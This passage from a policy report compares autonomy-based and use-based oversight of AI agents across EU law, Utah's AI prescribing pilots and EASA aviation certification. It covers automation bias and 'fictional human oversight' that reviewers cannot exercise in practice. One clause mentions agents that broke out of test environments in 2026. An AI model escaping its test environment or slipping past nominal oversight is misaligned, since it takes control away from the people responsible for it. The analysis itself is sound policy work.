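The word "separately" affects how many false matches get through. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4 per cent. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and tends to agree, that share rises towards 20 per cent.

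The requirement for a second reviewer need not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception can remove the second reviewer where mistakes can be especially harmful.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Oversight of this kind helps only if reviewers notice when the system is wrong, and experiments going back decades give reasons to doubt that they will. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment on flight tasks by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a 2020 study, even dermatologists became less accurate at judging skin conditions when an AI showed them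 a wrong answer.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies closer to the way people now use AI. Human judges had access to the output of a system they knew was usually right but sometimes wrong. In one study, they could interact with it freely, after either a preparatory intervention or none. The paper concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is "non-trivial", which suggests that a warning label may not be enough.

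These experiments are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is in a particular office. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial verification tasks, and that much of the other literature is conceptual. An error rate from a flight task wouldn't transfer to mortgage applications, because a loan officer has different training and information, and perhaps a manager who wants decisions made quickly.

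The evidence supports the Act's treatment of advisory systems as high-risk, because advice can lead an expert to a worse answer than the expert would have reached alone. But it also weakens the case for Article 14's reliance on reviewers, who may miss many of the errors they are supposed to catch.

If a bank scores 10,000 applications a month and gets 3 per cent of the scores wrong, it makes 300 errors. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of them leave 30 applicants with a wrong score, while reviewers who catch 30 per cent leave 210. The bank could have the same written oversight procedure in both cases. If four officers each spend 160 hours a month on reviews, they have less than four minutes per application, whether or not they know about automation bias.

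*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for an arrangement that only looks like control. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their employer to reach an independent judgement, and checking whether they were able to change outcomes. Article 14 leaves room for such tests, since it requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively". A regulator could ask the bank to plant false scores and report how many its officers found. But the article sets no minimum catch rate, and it requires awareness of automation bias rather than proof that reviewers can resist it.

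Another answer is to move some oversight to an earlier stage. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reactive oversight reaches structural limits with agents, and that the duty of effective oversight may oblige providers to design for anticipatory oversight as well. This makes sense when an agent acts faster than anyone can read. For example, a lender could decide in advance that its agent may never refuse an applicant whose file is incomplete, but it would still need someone to notice cases nobody had foreseen.

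### When the duties apply, and what the Commission says about agents

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Under the original timetable, those for the Annex III list would have started in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July, changed the Act, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The official dates are now:

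| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Annex III list, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. Until the standard on oversight is ready, providers have little official detail on what effective oversight of an agent involves.

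The Act does not mention AI agents as a category. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. An agent must therefore follow whichever rules fit its use. The Commission also says that a model's autonomy can be a factor in deciding whether it poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for the company that makes it. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and is seeking outside help to evaluate their safety.

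In November 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had asked the Commission to clarify its position. Lagodinsky warned that the Act's definition of an AI system, which refers to outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", might not cover an agent's autonomous actions. The Commission's view that the definition covers agents is reasonable, because "such as" leaves the list open and an agent has to decide on a payment before making it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

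Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission also treats several linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a company can't avoid the duties by splitting a credit decision among five small agents. If a provider markets a general-purpose system for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the whole system counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests the system can be used for them.

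### A credit scorer and an invoice agent

An agent that scores mortgage applicants is on the Annex III list. It is high-risk even if it only gives the score to a loan officer who makes every decision. The procedural exemption almost certainly does not apply, because scoring people on their income and payment history is profiling.

The boundaries of this high-risk category have little to do with autonomy. The draft guidelines exclude agents that assess companies for loans and agents used solely for holiday loans, which the Commission doesn't consider an essential service. A bank could therefore let an agent refuse holiday loans with no human involvement and have no high-risk duties for it, while a mortgage scorer that only advises would need risk management, declared accuracy, a conformity assessment and human oversight.

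If the manufacturer operated in the EU, its invoice agent would probably fall outside the category as well, because paying suppliers isn't a listed use and the agent doesn't assess anyone's creditworthiness. This holds for all three of the agent's possible settings, from one where a clerk approves every payment to one where the agent settles mismatches alone. The Act would not require the company to have anyone check an $80,000 payment to a supplier whose bank details had just changed.

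Two changes could alter the result without making the agent more autonomous. The company might start using it to decide which self-employed suppliers can get a loan, based on their personal finances. The agent would then be scoring people's credit, and the company could take on a provider's duties for changing the system's purpose. Or the company might have bought a general-purpose agent whose maker advertises it for every kind of office work, including hiring. Under the draft guidelines, the agent would be high-risk because of how its maker sells it, even if this company used it only for invoices.

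### Use or autonomy as the trigger

There are good reasons to base obligations on use. A family refused a mortgage because of a wrong score loses the house whether the software or a loan officer issued the refusal. A provider also has to meet its duties before it sells the system, when it knows what the product is for but may not know which actions each customer will require a person to approve. If systems with low autonomy were exempt, a provider could sell a system that requires approvals and a customer could later turn them off.

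Autonomy alone would also be a poor trigger for legal obligations. An email spam filter acts without approval thousands of times a day, but few people would want every spam filter to undergo a conformity assessment.

A list of uses omits harms that its drafters did not associate with a particular use. The invoice agent can lose $80,000 in one afternoon, and the agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 were not being used for credit scoring, which is on the list. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, whereas an agent's risks depend on the tools it is given and the environment it runs in after it is sold. Adding uses to the list would help only where people can predict those uses.

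A workable compromise would keep the list and also cover agents that can take costly, irreversible actions without approval. This would require defining "costly" and "irreversible", and other frameworks have had trouble with reversibility. But it would cover the invoice agent in its usual setting and exclude the spam filter, as long as people can recover blocked messages.

### Liability that follows control

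Soder, Smakman and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy*, propose using autonomy to address a different legal question, that of who pays when an agent causes harm. The revised version in the think tank Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) grades agents from Level 1 to Level 5 by how general their functions are, who decides when and how they act, and how much access they have to outside tools. Like ExxonMobil's allowed levels, these levels combine autonomy with scope.

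The model is British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the "user-in-charge" is not criminally liable for how the car drives while it is driving itself. The manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. A 2018 act deals with civil claims. Under the two acts together, an insurer compensates the victim quickly and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm.

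For agents, responsibility would likewise move from the user to the developer as the user loses control. Interface is unclear about when this happens. According to its summary, responsibility begins to shift at Levels 3 and 4, but in the main text it stays largely with users up to Level 3 and moves away from them at Levels 4 and 5. At Level 5, the developer might face strict liability, which means paying for harm even after taking reasonable care.

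The policy brief criticises use-based rules because they suit systems confined to one field but become complicated for general-purpose agents. It also predicts that liability will change how developers build agents. A developer who faces a higher standard of care at Level 5 may prefer to sell a Level 3 or 4 agent that asks for approval before financial transactions. That incentive would apply to the invoice agent, which the AI Act's high-risk duties probably don't cover. But it would not cap autonomy, because a developer willing to pay for the damage could still sell a Level 5 agent for any kind of work.

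Britain requires self-driving cars to be authorised before they go on the road, so passengers have some official assurance that the cars are safe. No such system exists for agents, which weakens the comparison between the two. Interface acknowledges this and asks whether Level 5 agents should need authorisation in certain high-risk contexts, but does not answer. There was also little evidence of how well the liability rules worked when Interface published the brief in April 2025, because self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads.

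A car's passenger also can't choose how much of the driving the software was built to do, whereas an agent's owner can often choose how much the agent does without approval. If the manufacturer's finance director turned off approvals to save the clerk's time, and a fraudulent $80,000 payment went through, it would be odd to excuse the company because it no longer had control. Interface recognises this danger and wants users to remain responsible for the decision to deploy an agent. A court would need to know who chose the setting, what the developer had told them about the risk, and whether the agent could have been set to require approval for large payments.

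## Medicine: levels of clinical autonomy and prescribing pilots in Utah

The EU's AI Act requires providers to match human oversight to a system's autonomy but has no table showing how. Medicine has a similar gap. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, existing frameworks don't clearly define how oversight should change as autonomy grows, or what level of review is still meaningful. A scale published in November 2026 is meant to fill this gap. Utah has begun to let AI systems prescribe a few drugs, with doctors reviewing less at each successive stage.

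### Five levels for a single clinical action

Liu and Liu (2026) propose a "clinical autonomy gradient" from A0 to A4 in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The table applies the levels to an invented patient who takes tablets for high blood pressure.

| Level | Name | What the software does for this patient |
|---|---|---|
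| A0 | Informational support | Shows recent blood pressure readings and the current prescription |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggests a renewal, which a doctor then writes |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the renewal order and sends it once a doctor has approved it for this patient |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends the renewal itself if the patient meets conditions fixed in advance |
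| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the blood pressure for months and changes the drug or dose as readings come in |

The software's level depends on whether it has authority to carry out the action and whether a person authorises each case, not on how capable it is. Liu and Liu describe other features separately, including how strongly the software influences a decision, how far its actions extend over time and how much its scope can change.

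The level applies to a task and an action together, within a particular workflow. A single level for a whole product would be misleading, because a hospital assistant may summarise charts, answer patients' messages and order tests. The task alone isn't specific enough either, because software responding to a patient's low potassium could order another blood test or prescribe potassium. Prescribing is riskier, since a wrong dose of potassium can stop the heart, whereas an unnecessary blood test is a nuisance. Zeltser's security matrix likewise sets a level for each kind of action in each workflow.

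The autonomy level depends on the workflow. The same order can be at A2 on a ward where a doctor signs it and at A3 on a ward where it is released under a standing protocol.

### Preparing an order and sending it

Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A1, the software gives advice, and a doctor who agrees still has to write the order. At A2, the order is ready to be released, so a careless click has the same effect as a considered decision. Liu and Liu therefore require explicit, informed authorisation for each case before the system releases the order. A doctor who selects 40 renewals and presses "approve all" wouldn't meet that standard. If each renewal takes two minutes to read properly, reading all 40 takes 80 minutes, so A2 may save less time than a hospital hoped.

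The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, a system can act without anyone authorising the specific case at the time. A doctor's approval of the general protocol last year does not count as approval of today's prescription. An order that goes out after ten minutes unless a doctor cancels it also belongs at A3, because the doctor has not explicitly authorised it.

*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats its Level 3 as the critical transition, because delegated execution begins there. Zeltser describes the step from L2 to L3 as the biggest jump in authority for the same reason. The two scales were written for quite different work, so their agreement is some evidence that the end of case-by-case approval is a useful boundary between levels.

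### Permissions, evidence and grounds for withdrawal

In medicine, a scope of practice defines what a nurse, pharmacist or doctor may do. Liu and Liu adapt the idea to software with an **automation scope of practice**, which records what a system may do and under what conditions. For the blood pressure renewals, it could name the permitted drugs, require a recent kidney test and exclude pregnant patients.

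An **autonomy safety case** links that authority to evidence from the particular deployment and to the risks that remain. It requires more than Feng and colleagues' "autonomy case", which only has to show that an agent stays within its autonomy level. It is also narrower than sector-specific validation. Good results at a city hospital with complete electronic records might not justify the same authority at a rural clinic where half the test results arrive by fax.

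When the conditions for an action's authority no longer hold, Liu and Liu want the hospital to withhold, downgrade or suspend the action. If the laboratory connection broke and the system could no longer access kidney tests, the hospital could downgrade renewals from A3 to A2, so that a doctor checks the results elsewhere before approving. If the system began to mix up patients' records, suspension would make more sense, because a doctor might approve an order that looked correct but belonged to another patient.

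Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate, but they don't set a fixed cap. Their companion article, *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), comes closer to setting one for physical systems, such as surgical assistants and machines that move patients. In it, competence is necessary for authority but isn't enough. Staff must also be able to detect a credible failure, interrupt it, and reverse or clinically compensate for the harm, and the possible consequences must be bounded. In an example about repositioning a patient, failing these criteria leads to restriction, redesign or refusal, however well the machine usually performs.

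Both articles are viewpoints, and neither reports a trial. Liu and Liu apply the gradient to documented systems and invented scenarios, which shows how to classify an action but not whether delegating it is safe. They call for independent studies of whether assessors agree on the levels, how much work the method creates and how it affects patient care.

### How Utah suspends its own rules

Utah created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to study AI and test changes to state rules. Under sections 13-72-401 to 13-72-403 of the Utah Code, the office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" that adjusts or sets aside a state rule for one company and one specified product. The agency that regulates the field must also sign. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The first term can last up to 12 months, and the office may grant two extensions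 of the same length, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The state can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. Patients keep their right to sue, and the company must carry malpractice insurance that covers harm from AI, or insure itself. Every prescription carries a physician's name and licence number, even if no physician has read it. This gives the patient someone to hold responsible, but a pharmacist can't tell from the name alone whether anyone reviewed the decision.

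### Renewing old prescriptions

The earlier pilot uses an AI system from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It began in January 2026, covering 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The system is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It asks about side effects, allergies, interactions and whether the drug still works, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

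In Phase 1 a physician approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, which puts the action at A2. In Phase 2 the system sends renewals itself and a physician reviews them soon afterwards. In Phase 3 physicians check only a random sample. Phases 2 and 3 are both at A3. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the original plan, which was to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

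The state has since tightened the rule for leaving Phase 1. The rule used to require 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one for each of the 192 drugs. It now requires 250 for each group of medications, and the office must still approve the move. This is close to what Liu and Liu recommend, because a good record on one kind of drug no longer earns authority over all the others. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

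Results from the first five months came out in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI escalated the other 28 per cent to a physician, TechTarget reports. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

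These figures mean that in about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests, the AI recommended a renewal that the reviewer disagreed with. At A3, those renewals would have gone to a pharmacist before any physician saw them. Not all of them were necessarily mistakes. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that most disagreements involved mild risk. If clinicians disagree that often among themselves, someone has to examine the individual disagreements to tell unsafe renewals from differences in professional habits, because an agreement rate can't separate them.

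About three months after launch, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The pilot was still in Phase 1, so this record reflects AI and physicians working together. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards greatly limit harm to "typical users", but this is less reassuring about people who lie to get a drug. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

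### New prescriptions for acne

A renewal starts from a clinician's earlier decision, but Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, lets an AI issue the first prescription. The AI assesses adults with acne from facial photographs and structured medical information before prescribing. The service started at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

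The AI chooses from pre-approved topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't order oral drugs, including isotretinoin, once sold as Accutane. Fixed rules, which the state calls hard stops, block or escalate cases in which the patient is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a known reason to avoid the drugs.

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (Bruce and ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages of review. In its answers about Nolla and similar pilots, Utah describes its staged model differently in several details.

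| Stage | As reported at launch | The state's account | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent Utah physicians approve each one | A2 |
| 2 | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews the decisions daily, up to the 500th patient | Physicians review the decisions weekly | A3 |
| 3 | A physician checks a weekly sample | Physicians audit at least 10 per cent each month, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement | A3 |

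The state says a company can apply to leave Stage 1 only after "hundreds of cases" with at least 95 per cent agreement and no missed hard stop. That seems inconsistent with a first stage of 100 patients. The difference matters because the AI gains the authority to act alone when Stage 1 ends. The later move to sampling lowers the chance that someone notices a mistake, but gives the AI no new authority.

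Neither account puts the AI at A4, because it works from a fixed menu and can't add to it or experiment with a patient's treatment over several months. A case it hands to a physician no longer counts as A3, since the physician makes the decision.

Utah also has a downgrade of the kind that Liu and Liu propose. A company must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses autonomous prescribing and moves the system from A3 back to A2, with full physician review. This is a good safeguard for problems that people notice.

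### What 100 or 500 patients can reveal

The patient numbers in this pilot are far too small to rule out a rare serious error. If the AI made no errors in 100 patients, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, and after 500 it could be 0.6 per cent, by the same calculation as for the invoice agent's record. Suppose that one patient in 5,000 has an early skin cancer that the AI mistakes for a pimple. The chance that such a patient appears among the first 100 is 2 per cent, and among the first 500 about 10 per cent. The reviewing physician would then have to recognise the cancer in the same photograph.

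They are also a modest test of ordinary performance. An AI with a true agreement rate of 92 per cent would have about an 18 per cent chance of reaching 95 per cent or better on 100 patients. Nolla reports that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its AI's recommendations in real cases. If the rate were exactly 96 per cent, physicians would disagree with about 16 of the 400 prescriptions for patients 101 to 500, after those patients had already received them.

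The best defence of such small numbers is that the pilot limits the possible harm. The wrong cream will usually irritate the skin or waste a few weeks, and the patient can stop using it. A test on 100 patients is therefore much easier to accept than it would be for an AI that prescribes insulin. But the drug list limits only the harm from the drugs themselves, not the harm from a missed diagnosis, which depends on what the patient has.

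Agreement between the AI and a physician is also weak evidence of good outcomes. A physician who reads the same questionnaire won't know about an allergy the patient forgot to mention, and a review on the day of the prescription happens before most side effects would appear. Utah requires monthly safety summaries and offers patients a free consultation with a physician at any time, which should reveal some of these problems later.

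### The argument over the pilots

Utah's regulators justify the pilots partly as a way to improve access to care. Patients can struggle to renew prescriptions because of cost or a shortage of providers, especially in rural areas. The regulators also want data before they recommend a permanent change to the law, and they stress that an agreement is not an endorsement.

Utah's prescribing pilots do take account of criticality and reversibility. The state office says it is more reluctant to test a use if a mistake could do serious or lasting damage. All the pilots so far have excluded controlled substances, emergency care and unstable patients. These exclusions work like a cap while an agreement is in force. But the office also says that nothing is excluded forever and that riskier uses will need more evidence, so it treats the limits as open to revision.

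The strongest local objection came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot in a letter of April 2026. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new interactions and decide whether the dose is still right. Without that check, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

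The regulators refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician still reviewed every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that patients must see a clinician at regular intervals. The physician's review is a fair reason not to stop Phase 1, but it doesn't answer the objection to Phases 2 and 3, which remove that safeguard. The state has been more responsive on consultation, and a working group of the board now reviews new proposals.

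Critics outside Utah disagree about how dangerous renewals are. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen called the programme "a dangerous first step toward more autonomous medical practice", while the Stanford physician N. Lance Downing considered the task neither especially risky nor impressive. Both may be right about different drugs. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* singles out medicines that need frequent dose changes and patients whose condition can change quickly. A stable patient who has taken the same tablet for a long time is a much easier case.

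John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) in January that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. By October the association had published a governance framework for AI agents that requires evidence before AI is given clinical authority, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*. That position allows delegation, so the association's disagreement with Utah is about how much evidence is enough.

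### A draft law with a line at A2

On 24 November 2026 Utah's AI office published draft language for a law on clinical AI and hopes to refine it before the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises the draft's three classes of system. An assistive system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's decision. A directive system acts under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the action. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review".

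Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only in supervised pilots under a regulatory mitigation agreement. In ordinary practice in Utah, A2 would in effect be the highest level permitted for a clinical action. Unlike Ghanem's rule for security work, this cap wouldn't vary with the stakes, so it would be the same for an acne cream and a chemotherapy drug.

The draft also defines the review that keeps a system below that line. A licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, and must have the power to change or reject it. Several common arrangements wouldn't count:

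- reviewing only some of the outputs;
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it;
- making sure that the software worked or that every field is filled in, without judging the output itself;
- treating an output as approved unless a clinician objects;
- asking a clinician to judge too many outputs, or to judge them without enough time or information.

The last item addresses a weakness in most rules on human oversight, under which a hurried click can count as approval. It will be hard to enforce without a figure for "too many", but a hospital that gave one doctor 300 renewals an hour could no longer call that human review. Neither Nolla's daily after-the-fact review nor its later sampling is meaningful review under these definitions, so both would need an agreement even under the new law.

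For each AI tool, hospitals would have to record the version in use, its class, the patients it covers, who may act on its output, and when a clinician must review or overrule it. That record would contain much of what Liu and Liu want in an automation scope of practice.

A reviewer may have a legal reason to go along with the AI. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment at Brown University in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 72.9 per cent when an AI had flagged the bleed. A doctor who expects jurors to react this way may hesitate to overrule a warning that seems wrong. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms lowered the figure to 48.8 per cent, so information about error rates could protect independent judgement.

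### Federal validation by intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and doesn't assign them an autonomy level. Federal law defines a device by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. The evidence a maker needs depends on that use, the device's class and whether a comparable device is already on the market. This approach is closer to the EU's reliance on intended purpose than to A0 to A4.

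Human involvement still affects which software the FDA regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device if it advises health professionals who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients. The law doesn't use an autonomy scale, but much of the exempt software would be at A0 or A1.

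Regulators can also authorise highly autonomous systems. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. Its maker tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It correctly identified about 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and about 90 per cent of those without. This was a very narrow form of sector-specific validation. The authorisation covered only that use in adults with diabetes, so the same evidence wouldn't have allowed the maker to sell a glaucoma test.

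It is not settled whether Utah's systems need such a review. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Gerke asks whether Nolla's AI is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. The exemption for decision support looks hard to claim because the AI examines photographs and deals directly with patients.

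Utah says its agreements don't interfere with the FDA's authority, which is true but doesn't answer Gerke's argument. The state's application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* (Utah Department of Commerce), mentions FDA clearance only as one example of evidence that a product works. In its slides for the medical board, the state raises a more demanding possibility modelled on a doctor's career, in which the FDA would evaluate an AI's training before the AI entered a "digital residency" under state monitoring. The AI would have to pass that federal evaluation before a state let it treat any patients.

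## Aviation: certification by autonomy level and safety criticality

A regulator must approve new safety-related equipment before it flies, so an airline or manufacturer can't decide for itself when an AI system is good enough. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rates each AI application by how much authority the software has and how severe a failure would be. The scheme comes from the second issue of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (March 2024), which describes the evidence applicants should expect to produce. This guidance is not binding, but it prepares for later rules.

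### Who holds authority

| Level | Name | What the software and the person do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | The software analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision |
| 1A | Human augmentation | The software improves the information a person has; the person decides and acts |
| 1B | Cognitive assistance | The software helps the person choose an action; the person still decides and acts |
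| 2A | Cooperation | The software can choose and carry out actions that serve the person's own goal; the person can override it at any time |
| 2B | Collaboration | The person can still override, but the two work towards a shared goal with a shared picture of the situation |
| 3A | Advanced automation, safeguarded | The software decides and acts with full authority while a person monitors it remotely |
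| 3B | Advanced automation, unsupervised | The software decides and acts with no person involved |

*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* includes a Level 0 that was not in the 2024 classification. EASA (2026) wrote it for a conference of aviation authorities in September.

A system moves from Level 1 to Level 2 when it can carry out actions itself. At Level 2, the pilot or air traffic controller keeps full oversight and remains accountable. At Level 3, full oversight ends, and EASA accepts that it will have to reconsider who is accountable.

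EASA's Level 2 can include both a system that waits for the pilot to approve each action and one that acts at once while the pilot watches. Liu and Liu draw their delegation boundary between the two. Grouping them together is easier to defend in a cockpit, where trained pilots are already watching the instruments, than it would be in an office. But an outsider can't tell from the label "Level 2" whether anyone approved a particular action.

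### How severity changes the evidence

The second rating is the assurance level, which aviation already uses for ordinary software and electronics. Aircraft equipment gets a letter according to the worst likely effect of a failure, and the letter determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check it. EASA also uses the letters to decide which AI applications it will consider at all:

| Effect of a failure | Assurance level | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
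|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| Hazardous | B | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| Major | C | Accepted | Not accepted |
| Minor | D | Accepted | Accepted |

In supervised learning, engineers train a model on examples labelled with the right answer, while in unsupervised learning they train it to find patterns in unlabelled data. Air traffic software has its own scale, with similar limits.

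Every applicant must describe the system and assess its safety, security and ethics in full. The depth of the remaining work depends on the system's autonomy level and safety criticality. A Level 2 system needs evidence about how it and its user work together, which matters much less for a Level 1 assistant, and a level C system needs stronger proof than a level D one. EASA allows no reduction of the assurance level inside the AI component, so the harder requirements apply even when the AI is a small part of a larger machine.

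### A radio assistant goes through the procedure

One use case in EASA's concept paper is software that suggests radio frequencies to pilots. A version of it could listen to air traffic control and pick out the new frequency when one controller hands the flight to another.

The software is at Level 1B if it displays the frequency and the pilot tunes the radio, and at Level 2A if it tunes the radio itself and the pilot can change it back.

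The safety assessment depends on what happens when the software gets a digit wrong. With the display version, the crew would probably call, hear no reply and return to the previous frequency, which looks like a minor failure (level D). The crew might not notice the change with the self-tuning version and could miss an instruction to avoid another aircraft, a failure that an assessor could reasonably rate as major or worse. Greater authority can therefore raise the assurance level too, and at level B the application would no longer be acceptable. For some functions this limits autonomy indirectly, even though EASA's table of accepted applications does not mention it.

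Next comes **learning assurance**. EASA defines this as the planned work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements, cope with data it has not seen before and stay reliable when conditions vary. For the radio assistant, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Define the operational design domain, such as the languages, accents, cockpit noise and signal quality the software must handle.
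2. Collect and label recordings that represent all those conditions, and keep some of them apart for testing.
3. Train the model on the ground, measure its accuracy on the separate recordings, and estimate how well that accuracy will hold up on new speech.
4. Freeze the model, install it on the aircraft's computer and show that it still performs as it did in training.

Human factors work covers how pilots use the software. EASA's conference paper states that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The suggestion has to appear early enough to be useful, and the display could also show the words the software recognized, so that pilots can compare them with what they remember hearing. Crews would need to learn when the software tends to fail, for example in heavy static.

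Some risk will remain because engineers can't fully explain what the model has learned. Conventional software can reduce that risk, perhaps by rejecting any frequency that no controller in the region uses.

A similarly limited advisory system has been through part of a real approval process in the United States. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot always decides, so the function is at level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The two then agreed on what evidence would show compliance, without making any concessions for the software being AI.

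The network replaced an algorithm that needed more computing power, so engineers could compare its answers with those of an established method. Few jobs that companies want to give to agents have such a reference. The case is therefore encouraging mainly for narrow functions that conventional software can already perform.

### What the current proposal covers

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a rulemaking proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA wrote the specifications in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal will link them to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's article *Navigating the Runway*.

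In June 2026 EASA also released a third issue of the concept paper for consultation. EASA (2026) says this draft extends the guidance to more techniques and to Level 3, but the draft doesn't widen the rulemaking proposal.

| | NPA 2025-07 | Draft third issue of the concept paper |
|---|---|---|
| AI levels | 1 and 2 | Adds Level 3 |
| Techniques | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge |
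| Language models | Left for later | Ready-made models, under strict limits on criticality |

The description of the 2025 proposal's scope comes from Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The description of how the draft treats language models comes from a blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026).

EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits the criticality of AI systems and rules out learning during operation. A model may improve only on the ground, and each new version must go through a controlled change process. The limits at levels C and D come from the 2024 concept paper. ED-324, a draft international standard for machine learning in aviation, has the same limits. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its working group, which includes regulators, had not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

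### A temporary cap

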